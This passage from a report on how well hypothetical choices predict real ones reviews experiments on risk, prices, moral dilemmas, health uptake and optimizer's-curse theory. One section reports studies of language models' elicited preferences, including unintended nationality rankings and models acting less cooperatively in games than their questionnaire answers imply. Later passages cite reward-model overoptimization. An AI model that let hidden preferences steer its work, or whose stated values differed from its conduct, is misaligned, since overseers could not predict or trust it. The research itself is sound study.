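Everyone in this experiment worked through the small paid gambles before the large ones. Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected in 2005 that this mixed the effect of bigger prizes with the effect of having done the task before, and their own data showed that order explained part of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury replied with an experiment that removed the order effect. In that experiment, large real prizes still made people more cautious, and large imaginary ones still did not.

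Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, ran a much bigger test with 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 415 students. Participants did four tasks. They chose between sure amounts and an even chance of €45 or nothing, picked one of six even-chance gambles, completed a version of Holt and Laury's list, and decided how much of €24 to invest in a project that would either return 2.5 times the investment or lose it. For students, the sums were a quarter as large. Some participants received only a fixed fee, and the others were also paid the outcome of one randomly drawn decision.

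Payment had no significant effect in ten of the twelve comparisons (four tasks in each of three groups). Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where paid students and paid professionals were more cautious by about 0.27 of a standard deviation. Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, although both are in the direction that Holt and Laury found. Payment also had no significant effect on the spread of answers in any comparison or on the share of people who contradicted themselves on the list. Six months later, 213 of the students repeated the tasks under the other payment rule, and payment again made no significant difference.

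The experiment could have missed small effects. Among the professionals, it had a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.42 standard deviations. But finding no large effect across so many people is good evidence that unpaid questions work about as well as paid ones for gambles over modest sums.

This is compatible with Holt and Laury's result, because the largest single prize in Hackethal and colleagues' study was €60, while Holt and Laury's prizes ran to hundreds of dollars. Hackethal and colleagues make no claim about high stakes. It is less clear which result applies to the manager's gambles. An early failure of the new battery could cost the company millions, which suggests that she would be more cautious in reality than in an interview, but the money isn't hers. If the interview does make her seem less cautious than she is, her utility curve for lifetime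 will be wrong, and so will the weight the analyst gives to bad outcomes relative to good ones.

### Prices for things that people want

The bias is much larger when surveys ask people directly what they would pay for something. According to Haghani and colleagues, reviews of such surveys have found that hypothetical valuations are 1.2 to 3.13 times as high as real ones, depending on the review.

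The prices people say they would pay also seem easier to influence when the choice is hypothetical. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. They asked 218 students in Warsaw about a voucher for a hand-drawn portrait, and 786 visitors to a shopping centre about a painted mug. Each person first said whether they would pay either a low price (20 złoty for the voucher, 10 for the mug) or a high one (80 and 60), and then stated the most they would pay. Some answered hypothetically, while others answered under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and could end up spending their own money.

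| Item | Version | Average after low price | Average after high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | Hypothetical | 82 złoty | 98 złoty |
| Voucher | Real | 30 złoty | 29 złoty |
| Mug | Hypothetical | 34 złoty | 49 złoty |
| Mug | Real | 15 złoty | 16 złoty |

Hypothetical valuations were two to three times the real ones. The anchor raised hypothetical valuations by about 20% for the voucher and 45% for the mug, and had no significant effect on real ones. A significant effect in one group and not in the other does not prove that the anchor affected the groups differently. When Brzozowicz and Krawczyk tested that difference directly, it was not significant for the voucher but was highly significant in the larger mug experiment. An analyst who opens a hypothetical interview with a $200 battery may therefore get different answers from one who opens with a $100 battery.

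Making one random answer binding is the most direct remedy for inflated purchases, but the experimenter must be able to deliver at least one of the options, and the battery company can't yet deliver any. Two cheaper remedies keep the questions hypothetical. "Cheap talk" is a warning, given before the questions, that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks people who said they would buy how sure they are, and counts the unsure ones as refusals. Haghani and colleagues describe a study of road charges by Fifer and colleagues that compared motorists' survey answers with GPS records of their driving. That study and a later analysis found that both remedies reduced the bias.

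Letting people decline every option is not enough to prevent hypothetical bias. Haghani and colleagues found significant bias in eleven studies of consumer goods, eight of which let participants opt out or keep the status quo.

Researchers who study public goods instead try to persuade people that their answers matter. Vossler and colleagues concluded that people can answer truthfully about goods that aren't sold if they believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. The battery manager is in a similar position. No single answer leads to a battery being built, but she may know that the fitted function will be used to choose the design. That gives her a reason to think carefully, but also to exaggerate if she wants a particular design to win.

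### Prices for things that people want to avoid

People may overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices because spending imaginary money is painless. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, tested this explanation by having people pay to avoid something. If it is correct and nothing else differs between hypothetical and real choices, people should also overstate what they would pay to avoid something.

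In a brain-scanning experiment, 27 people saw pictures of 50 unpleasant foods, such as pigs' feet and canned oysters, and bid between $0 and $4 to avoid eating each one. They bid on all 50 hypothetically and then on all 50 for real. For the real bids, they knew that the experimenters would draw one trial at random and that anyone whose bid on it was too low would have to eat two or three spoonfuls of the food.

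Real bids averaged $1.92 and hypothetical bids $1.63, the reverse of the usual bias. Kang and Camerer attribute this to a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how strongly a feeling such as disgust will affect them later. Spending money is also unpleasant, but less viscerally so, and people seem to underestimate that unpleasantness less.

The foods kept nearly the same order when the bids were real. Average hypothetical and real bids had a correlation of 0.91 across the fifty foods, and the line that best predicted real bids from hypothetical ones had a slope of 0.96, so real bids for most foods were about 30 cents higher than hypothetical ones. An analyst could have relied on the hypothetical bids to find out which foods people hated most, but not how much money would make up for eating them.

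Everyone made the hypothetical bids first, so seeing each food a second time may have contributed to the increase. Kang and Camerer chose this order because real bids might have influenced later hypothetical ones. They cite an earlier experiment with consumer products in which real and hypothetical choices differed whichever came first.

The reversal makes it risky to apply the same correction everywhere. Warning people not to overstate their bids would have moved these hypothetical answers further from the real ones. Harrison (2024), in *Real choices and hypothetical choices*, asks whether a bias measured in one setting carries over to another. It seems not to carry over from attractive goods to unpleasant ones. People may value longer battery life partly because it spares them the unpleasantness of a dead device at a bad moment. If so, they might undervalue it in a survey, though disgust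 at food is a much stronger feeling than most owners will have about a battery.

### Options with several attributes

Testing whether people make the same trade-offs between attributes in real choices requires measuring more than a single price. Marketing researchers study this with conjoint analysis, a discrete choice experiment that estimates how much each product feature contributes to people's choices. Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty introduced an incentive-aligned version in 2005. Diners in a Chinese restaurant chose among dinner specials, either hypothetically or knowing that they would have to pay for and eat a meal based on their choices. Models fitted to the choices with real consequences were better than models fitted to the hypothetical ones at predicting further choices that the researchers had not used for fitting.

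Wlömert and Eggers later found the same advantage for a new music streaming service when they compared the predictions with what the same people did five months after its launch. The incentives could have improved prediction by reducing noise, correcting the level or correcting the weights, and better prediction alone does not show which of these happened.

Haghani and colleagues' synthesis helps to separate these. They collected 57 articles that compared hypothetical choice experiments with more realistic choices.

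| Field | Articles | Usual standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Answers that might become binding | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Answers that might become binding | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
| Health | 10 | Choices that people actually made | Little or no bias in 7 |
| Transport | 14 | Actual travel or laboratory tasks | Significant bias in 12 |

The health studies in this table all compared people's survey answers with the same people's decisions, which gave them a chance to be consistent, while many of the other studies compared separate groups. The articles also measured bias in different ways, and a single article could find bias by one measure but not by another. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank subjects by honesty.

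Many studies found bias in the share of people who would buy and in the total they would pay, but not in their trade-offs between attributes once the researchers had corrected for noise. In an experiment on beef steaks, Lusk and Schroeder found that hypothetical choices greatly overstated how often people would buy, but showed no significant bias in the extra amount people would pay for a better steak. Alfnes and colleagues found the same with salmon. The amount of noise differed between hypothetical and real choices in every field.

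This is fairly good news for the battery company. To choose which design to build, it mainly needs to know how many dollars a year of battery life is worth, and this is the kind of quantity that was most often similar in hypothetical and real choices. It should be much less confident about a sales forecast from the same survey.

There are important exceptions. Most of the transport studies measured how much money people would give up to save time, which is a trade-off. Brownstone and colleagues found that American drivers paid considerably more to avoid congestion than surveys implied. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, where the only difference was whether people really had to wait, the hypothetical value of waiting time was 70% of the real one. Haghani and colleagues suggest that people discount being stuck in traffic until they face it, as they do with having to eat an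 unpleasant food. Some other transport studies found a bias in the opposite direction, so this can't fully explain the results.

Real consequences can also change how much weight people give to one attribute relative to another. Aoki and colleagues found that information about a food's taste had more effect when people had to buy and eat the food, while information about its health risks had more effect when the choice was hypothetical. Perhaps people think more about health when filling in a form and more about taste when they are about to eat. A manager may similarly give more weight to safety or recycling in an interview than when she signs an order. Weights estimated from her interview answers would then differ from those behind her real decisions, even if she answered carefully.

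Hypothetical trade-offs seem least reliable when one attribute makes the chooser look good. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found a bias in what people said they would pay at the margin for a wildlife campaign, but no significant bias for an ordinary voucher. They suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a hypothetical donation lets them do so without spending any money. Because real donations can produce the same feeling, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter doubt that real payments reveal an unbiased value either.

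### Choices about harm to others

Experimenters can rarely make a choice real when it would harm somebody else. FeldmanHall and colleagues did so by asking people how much money they would give up to spare another person mild electric shocks. People kept more of the money when it and the shocks were real. Haghani and colleagues report that a follow-up narrowed this gap by giving people more detail about the situation. Answers to hypothetical moral questions may therefore differ from real choices partly because the questions leave out things people would notice, such as how much they stand to gain.

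People sometimes behave better than they predict. Teper and colleagues found that people given a chance to cheat on a mathematics test cheated less than people in a separate group predicted that they themselves would.

Dries Bostyn and colleagues published a test of the trolley problem in 2018. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Participants answered a set of such dilemmas and then came to a laboratory, where they saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. A machine appeared to be about to give the five mice a painful but non-lethal shock, and the participant could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The participants did not know that the machine would not shock any mice.

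In this real version, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group that only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. The share refusing to shock the single mouse was about twice as high in the hypothetical group (34% versus 16%).

People may give the number of victims more weight, and their own part in the harm less weight, when the victims are in front of them. But noise would also pull the percentage towards 50%. Under the probit rule, 84% would become 66% if hypothetical answers were about 2.4 times as noisy, even if nobody's values changed. A single yes-or-no choice can't distinguish between these explanations. Bostyn and colleagues would have needed several versions with different numbers of mice to see whether the rate of exchange had changed.

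Answers to the trolley dilemmas also did not predict who pressed the button, although they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. Hypothetical bias is only one possible reason the answers did not predict behavior. The dilemmas involved human deaths and the laboratory decision involved brief pain to mice, so someone could sincerely refuse to sacrifice a person and still be willing to shock a mouse.

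### Utilities elicited from language models

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes and fitted utility functions to the choices. They found that a model's choices could form a coherent ranking. The developers presumably did not intend some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. These rankings matter for safety if they also guide what a model does outside hypothetical choices.

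In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested one way that models' preferences might act as incentives. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They then fitted a utility function for each model and domain, using a rule much like the probit rule. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and none predicted fewer than 88.9%.

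The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts without being told which outcome went with each.

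The prospect of a preferred outcome did not detectably improve the models' writing. Over 8,400 pairs, text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that the panel did not declare a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since text written with an explicit instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons with text from the same prompt without it. The sponsor's cause also had some effect. Text written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with text from a prompt that named no cause.

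When Zhou and Ackerman checked other explanations, they found that a wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not produce a wider gap in essay quality, and that letting the models reason before writing made no difference. But the sponsor was fictional, and a model might treat the promise as part of a writing exercise. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of response to imaginary outcomes and, strictly speaking, includes no choice with real consequences.

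It also does not show that the fitted utilities fail to predict choices. A utility function is supposed to predict which outcome an agent will pick when given the choice, and a model writing an essay is not choosing between the sponsor's causes. Suppose the battery manager prefers B to C, and the company promises to build B if her next report wins an internal prize. If she writes her usual report, that does not mean she would order C. She may just be doing her job as she normally does, or may not connect the report with the battery.

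Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of behaviour, and their results fit this distinction. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their elicited preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising where to donate is close to choosing an outcome, so a utility function has the best chance of working there.

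Utilities fitted to one set of choices can fail to predict choices in another setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models fifteen questionnaires and tasks from behavioural economics, then had them play three games about shared resources. In the questionnaires, the models valued another player's payoff about as much as their own and gave considerable weight to the environment. In the games, their choices implied almost no concern for the other player and less concern for the environment than in the questionnaires. Utilities fitted to the questionnaires consistently underestimated the models' own earnings in the games, while a model of behaviour fitted to one game partly predicted behaviour in the others.

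This is a change in weights. Calling it hypothetical bias would be misleading, because the tokens were no more real for the models in the games than in the questionnaires. The other player was also a scripted program whose rule appeared in the prompt, so the models may have had less reason to give weight to its payoff. A person might reasonably give less weight to a program's payoff too, and would then need a utility function that includes who receives the money.

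## Field studies: predicting what people later choose

The battery company could also test its survey by putting one of the described batteries on sale and looking up which of the surveyed customers bought it. Health researchers have run similar tests using vaccination registers, insurance claims and medical files. In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) searched six databases up to July 2024 and found 14 studies that compared a discrete choice experiment with real health decisions. In the ten studies that gave enough detail to combine, researchers using the survey answers correctly predicted 89% of the people who later accepted a vaccine, test or treatment, but only 52% of those who refused.

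### Turning survey answers into a forecast

In a simple example question from *Saying yes, doing no?* (Huls, 2022), a patient can choose either of two treatments or no treatment. The treatments differ in years of life gained, side effects and whether they are pills or injections.

The analyst fits a utility function to the answers and sets the utility of refusing at zero. To forecast a real programme, the analyst describes it using the survey's attributes and works out its utility V for each person. A logistic curve converts this into a probability of accepting:

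P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)).

The customer in the earlier example would pay up to $130 for a 5-year battery and $10 more for each extra year. Buying design B at $140 leaves him $40 better off. If each dollar of gain adds 0.02 to V, then V is 0.8 and he has a 69% chance of buying.

Averaging these probabilities over all customers gives a forecast of total sales. To predict each customer's choice, the analyst usually counts everyone above 50% as a buyer. The two methods can give very different totals. If every customer had a 69% chance of buying, averaging would give a forecast of 69% buying, and counting everyone above 50% would give 100%.

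The researchers then compare each prediction with the records. Sensitivity is the share of people who accepted whose choice the survey predicted correctly, and specificity is the same share among people who refused. Both are needed because predicting that everybody will accept gives a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

### What the pooled figures imply for uptake

The 95% confidence intervals around Zhang and colleagues' estimates run from 77% to 95% for sensitivity and from 32% to 72% for specificity. I², the estimated share of variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. Specificity ranged from 6% to 94% across studies, so the pooled 52% is a poor guide to the specificity of the next survey.

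In 2018, Matthew Quaife and colleagues pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%. Much of the higher specificity in the newer analysis comes from three studies by one Dutch team. When Zhang and colleagues left those studies out, specificity fell to 39% and sensitivity to 85%.

Low specificity inflates a forecast of uptake. Suppose half the people offered a programme really accept it. With the 2025 figures, the survey marks 89% of the accepters as accepting, and also 48% of the refusers:

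0.89 × 0.5 + (1 − 0.52) × 0.5 = 0.685.

The forecast is 68.5% and the truth is 50%. With Quaife and colleagues' figures it would have been 77%.

For any real uptake a, the same sum simplifies to

forecast = 0.48 + 0.41a.

Programmes with real uptakes of 30%, 50% and 70% would get forecasts of about 60%, 69% and 77%. All three forecasts are too high, but they are in the right order. A health service could use them to identify the programme that would attract the most people, but it would waste money if it used them to decide how many vaccine doses to order. When real uptake is above about 81%, the forecasts are too low, because the survey then misclassifies more accepters than refusers.

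The ranking is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity are similar for all the programmes. The large differences between studies make this doubtful. Suppose sensitivity is 89% for two programmes, but specificity is 52% for the first and 20% for the second. If 50% of people accept the first and 40% accept the second, the forecasts are 68.5% and 84%, so the less popular programme is ranked higher.

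### Influenza vaccination

Some of the best results come from studies of influenza vaccination in Dutch general practices. *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020) compared survey answers with actual vaccinations for the 377 of 499 people with complete data. About 65% of them were vaccinated, so there were many refusals to predict.

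The models predicted 91% of individual choices correctly, and got total uptake right, when they allowed people to differ in both their preferences and the noise in their answers. Noise matters because utility can only be estimated from the answers relative to the noise in them. If a second battery customer has the same preferences as the first but answers with twice the noise, his V for design B is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and his predicted chance of buying is 60% instead of 69%. Under a model that assumed equal noise for everyone, his lower V would be interpreted as a weaker preference for the battery.

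A forecaster without vaccination records would have had to choose this type of model in advance. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) provides some evidence that this would have been a good choice. It reports a larger experiment with six versions of the survey, covering influenza vaccination and bowel cancer screening. Models that allowed for both kinds of difference correctly predicted total uptake of the vaccination and the screening, whatever the number of options per question. But the experiment was run by the same Dutch team, so it doesn't show how well the approach works elsewhere.

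De Bekker-Grob and colleagues compared stated choices with the records and found that 49 people, or 13%, had acted differently from what they had said. Zhang and colleagues counted 32 of them who had been expected to accept but did not, and 17 who had been expected to decline but accepted. In interviews, attitudes, social support, planning, practical barriers and intentions helped to explain the mismatch. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues concluded that the obstacles are more likely to be factors outside the survey's attributes, such as religion, social norms and other goals. They recommended investigating those obstacles before writing the survey.

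### Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns

Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, offered people the product described in the survey, which the battery company can't yet do. They wrote to the parents of 2,000 Dutch babies less than two weeks old, and 906 replied. The national programme did not yet offer hepatitis B vaccination to all newborns. In each of four questions, parents chose between two imaginary vaccination situations and rated how certain they were that they would vaccinate in the one they chose. The researchers treated ratings below 6 out of 10 as refusals.

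The situations differed in six attributes, including side effects, the source of official reassurance and whether the parents' friends were vaccinating. The friends' choices had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.70, compared with 0.39 for knowing that side effects were like those of regular vaccines.

Four weeks later, parents who had agreed to a follow-up study received an offer of a combined vaccine that included hepatitis B. Lambooij and colleagues checked the national register two and a half months after the invitations. They had both kinds of data for 247 parents:

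| | Really accepted | Really refused |
|---|---|---|
| Survey predicted acceptance | 191 | 33 |
| Survey predicted refusal | 17 | 6 |

The predictions were right for 197 parents, or 80%. But the survey identified only 6 of the 39 who refused, and about three-quarters of its predictions of refusal were wrong. The predictions did not match parents' choices statistically significantly better than chance.

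Counting individual predictions gave a forecast uptake of 91%, while actual uptake was 84%. Averaging the model's probabilities over all respondents gave 76%, with an interval from 44% to 94%, which is too wide to tell whether the forecast succeeded or failed. The two forecasts also describe different groups, since the 247 parents in the first were better educated and more favourable to vaccination than the other respondents.

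The way the vaccine was offered may have caused some of the errors. An ethics board required Lambooij and colleagues to ask accepting parents to inform their family doctor, and to emphasise that insurance covered any harm caused by the study. Parents who had sincerely said yes to a vaccine might well hesitate after reading about the insurance. Parents who declined stayed in the regular programme and needed no special voucher.

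### How much a majority guess would achieve

Since 84% of the parents accepted, predicting acceptance for everyone, without using the survey, would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the survey's predictions. Zhang and colleagues' published counts allow the same comparison for all twelve sets of predictions in their analysis. In the table, the majority guess is the prediction that everyone will do what most people in that study did.

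| Decision | People | Survey correct | Majority guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccination (2019 study) | 418 | 94% | 63% |
| Influenza vaccination (2020 study) | 377 | 87% | 65% |
| Preventive tuberculosis treatment | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Mouth device for sleep apnoea | 138 | 62% | 56% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2019 study) | 406 | 97% | 92% |
| Air-pressure mask for sleep apnoea | 138 | 64% | 59% |
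| Bowel cancer screening (2022 study) | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 74% | 76% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% |
| Alcohol advice in pharmacies | 162 | 55% | 73% |
| Heart screening in pharmacies | 133 | 43% | 71% |

The survey does better in six cases and worse in six. It leads by more than ten points only for influenza vaccination, where using the modelled figure of 91% would widen the 2020 study's lead. A percentage of correct predictions therefore means little unless we know how divided the people were. Similarly, the Instagram engineer's random pairs made a rough utility function look excellent.

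This comparison somewhat understates how useful the surveys are, because the majority guess takes the more common choice from the actual results. Someone planning a new programme may not know which choice will be more common. In the pharmacy studies, most people refused, which a planner might not have foreseen. A majority guess also can't identify who will refuse. The pooled figures imply that a survey would be right about 70% of the time in an evenly divided group, compared with half the time for a majority guess. Surveys should therefore help most where people are closely divided, but few field studies cover such cases.

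### Testing uptake does not test trade-offs

In nearly all of these decisions, people either accepted or refused a single option. The company mainly needs to decide which battery to build, and an accurate sales forecast for one battery might not be enough to make that choice.

Suppose the company sells only design B, at $140. Under one fitted function, a customer would pay $130 for a 5-year battery and $10 for each extra year. Under another, he would pay $100 for a 5-year battery and $16 for each extra year. B leaves him $40 better off under both functions, so they give the same chance of a purchase. But under the second function, design C would leave him $60 better off, and the company should have built C. The company can't distinguish the two functions from sales of B alone, however many customers it follows.

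None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues found checked whether the estimated trade-offs between attributes matched those in real decisions. So health records provide little direct support for the laboratory finding that trade-offs often stay the same when choices become real.

A study of hospital choice came closest to this report's question, because the real options differed on several attributes. Salampessy and colleagues compared survey forecasts with insurance claims for Dutch patients who needed cataract or breast cancer surgery. Their model predicted that 53.6% of cataract patients would go to a hospital known for high-quality care, and 34.4% did. For breast cancer, it predicted that 58.5% would choose the hospital known for superior care, but 21.7% did, and most patients used nearby hospitals.

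Patients may have given quality more weight in the survey and distance more weight when they had to travel. If so, relying on the survey would lead a hospital to spend on the wrong improvement. But the patients may instead never have seen the quality ratings, or may have gone where their doctor sent them. Claims data record which hospital each patient used but not why.

Linley and Hughes surveyed people whose job resembles the battery manager's, the members of the body that appraises new medicines in Wales. They asked members to choose between medicines that differed in number of patients, health gained per patient and cost per unit of health gained. Models fitted to those choices correctly predicted 64% of the body's real decisions. Evidently, a few stated attributes may not capture a decision even when experienced professionals make it.

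Accurate totals can also hide errors, because wrong predictions in opposite directions cancel out. In rural Tanzania, Kruk and colleagues predicted from a survey that 56.7% of women would give birth at home, and 60.8% did. A clinic deciding whether to spend on better equipment or friendlier staff would need to know how much weight women give to each, and an accurate total doesn't show that the survey got those weights right.

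### Different beliefs and obstacles in the real world

A forecast can fail even when people reported their preferences accurately, because the choice they later face may differ from the one in the survey. A survey presents a vaccine's side effects as facts, but a parent at home may doubt the official figures. Someone who wants a vaccination may forget to book it. The battery customer may prefer B to every rival and still not buy it because his shop doesn't stock it.

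Other people's opinions can affect a choice more than any attribute of the options. Zhang and colleagues cite work by de Bekker-Grob and others in which partners, parents, friends and health professionals influenced mothers' vaccination decisions far more than the vaccine's attributes did. They also mention that researchers abandoned a planned survey on prostate cancer treatment during testing because they could not ignore the influence of patients' doctors and partners.

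Preferences may change too. In Singapore, Özdemir and colleagues underestimated how many women would choose an epidural during childbirth, and their models' predictions matched 60% to 71% of real choices. Perhaps pain feels less important in a questionnaire than in labour, just as disgust felt less important to people making hypothetical bids to avoid unpleasant foods than to those making real ones. We can't tell from the records alone whether this was the cause.

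The survey can influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. In the chlamydia study, participants went from the questionnaire to an appointment with a doctor who offered them the test. They may have been more willing to accept it than other patients because they had just thought about the pros and cons. None of the 14 studies reported how people who answered the survey differed from people who didn't, so it is unclear how far the results apply to everyone else.

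### Calibrating hypothetical answers on real choices

If hypothetical answers are wrong in a regular way, an analyst may be able to forecast behaviour without knowing why they are wrong. In *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013) proposed using hypothetical answers as data to predict choices, rather than assuming that people will choose as they say.

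Suppose the battery company has sold many earlier products and surveys people about each one. It finds that the share of people who actually buy a product is about 5 percentage points plus 0.4 times the share who say they would. In the survey for the new battery, 60% say they would buy it at $140 and 75% at $120. The calibrated forecasts are 29% and 35%, so cutting the price should raise the share who buy by 6 points instead of the 15 that people's answers suggest. The company can include other answers in the same calculation, such as how tempting a product seems or whether buying it would impress other people.

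Bernheim and colleagues tested the method on 189 snacks priced at 25 or 75 cents. One group made real decisions, knowing that one would be binding, and other groups made hypothetical choices or gave ratings. The real purchase rate was 7.50 percentage points higher at 25 cents than at 75 cents. The preferred model predicted a rise of 7.66 points, using the hypothetical data and only the real purchases at 75 cents.

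Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (2021). The unadjusted hypothetical choices implied a price effect of 15.9 points, about twice the real effect. A cheap-talk warning raised the estimate to 18.8 points, making the forecast worse.

They also tested the method on a microfinance website, where people lend to small borrowers and sponsors sometimes match the loans. Matched borrowers raised money much faster, but sponsors tended to choose borrowers who were already appealing. They had 833 online workers rate 300 borrower profiles, some shown with a match and some without. In a separate experiment, they arranged matches for an arbitrary tenth of new loans and found an effect of 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale of fundraising speed. A simple comparison of matched and unmatched loans gave 2.55, while the calibrated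 estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.63. The calibrated estimates were clearly closer, but the experiment's standard error was 0.33, so it could not rule out modest errors in them.

The method needs real choices in a good number of similar cases, and the relationship between answers and behaviour must hold in the new case. Bernheim and colleagues also want survey respondents who resemble the real decision makers but are not the same people, because answering a survey can affect a later choice and a past choice can affect a survey answer. Respondents must also be able to picture the option. A photograph may be enough for a chocolate bar, but someone buying a car will take test drives and talk to friends.

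The new case should also produce answers within the range the analyst has already seen. For nearly every item in the snack data, more than half of respondents were willing to pay 25 cents, so purchases at that price gave little information about items that few people wanted. Bernheim and colleagues predicted a price effect of 14.7 points when they calibrated willingness-to-pay answers on those purchases alone, and 7.8 points when they calibrated the same answers on purchases at 75 cents.

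Even when these conditions hold, a calibrated model predicts people's behaviour, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. If customers reject durable batteries because the packaging is confusing, the model will forecast low sales. That forecast is useful for deciding how many batteries to make, but it is a poor reason to conclude that customers don't want them.

The manager probably can't use calibration for her own decision. She chooses a battery design only once every few years, and Bernheim and colleagues advise against using their method where each case involves a different individual or where one person makes both the policy and the choice that follows from it. The company could calibrate a sales forecast on its earlier products if it had enough of them. But a first battery with a new chemistry might have no comparable products, and the company would then have no sales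 records to use in correcting the survey answers.

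## Theory: why optimising an approximate utility function can go wrong

A company with no comparable products has to use an elicited utility function without checking it against sales. The function's errors do more harm when the company searches more widely, because a wide search tends to find the designs whose utility is most overestimated. These overestimates can come from random errors in individual scores, an omitted attribute, or a search beyond the range that the questions covered, and these problems have different remedies.

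### Picking the luckiest error

Suppose all the designs under consideration are equally good. The company's scores are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-scoring design is then the one with the most favourable error. On average, its score is too high by about 0.04 if there are 3 designs, 0.13 if there are 100 and 0.16 if there are 1,000. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when each estimate is unbiased.

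The effect is smaller when some designs are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three alternatives. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the score is too high by 0.07 standard deviations, and the winner is the best option 98% of the time. The manager's designs B and C have utilities of 0.62 and 0.60. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, these are only 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the company would rank B above C only 61% of the time.

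Disappointment doesn't mean that the company chose badly. If all the designs are equally good, no other choice would have been better. If they differ, and both the true utilities and the errors are normally distributed and independent, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true utility to expect from a given score:

expected true utility = m + (score − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

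Here m is the average true utility, s is the standard deviation of the true utilities, and e is the standard deviation of the errors, which average zero. With m = 0.50, s = 0.10 and e = 0.05, the fraction is 0.8. A design that scores 0.75 is worth 0.70 on average, and one that scores 0.80 is worth 0.74. Designs with higher scores are still better on average, so searching more helps, but by less than the scores suggest.

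Selection on error does harm when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the company has tested design B so thoroughly that its score of 0.62 is exact. It also considers designs with an untried chemistry, each with a true utility of 0.50 and a score whose error has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10 untried designs, the chance that at least one outscores B is 8%. With 100 it is 56%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. Choosing an untried design instead of B lowers true utility by 0.12, so here the company would do better to consider fewer untried designs.

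Rare but very large errors can also make a wide search worse than a narrow one. Suppose true utilities are normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The scores are exact, except that one design in a thousand has a faulty test record that raises its score above all the correct ones.

| Designs searched | Chance that the winner has a faulty record | Average true utility of the winner |
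|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Searching 100 designs is better than searching 10, but searching 10,000 is no better than picking a design blindfold.

The general version of this result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a proxy that is the sum of true utility and an independent error, and keep only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and true utility a much lighter one, the average true utility of the remaining options falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, the average rises indefinitely.

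Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The faulty records produce the weak form, because their errors are independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a heavy-tailed case in which the expected true value falls to zero as the measure rises. Something similar could happen to the company if cells that died immediately left empty test records and its software treated these as showing no failures, because the worst designs would then get the best scores.

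### Leaving out an attribute

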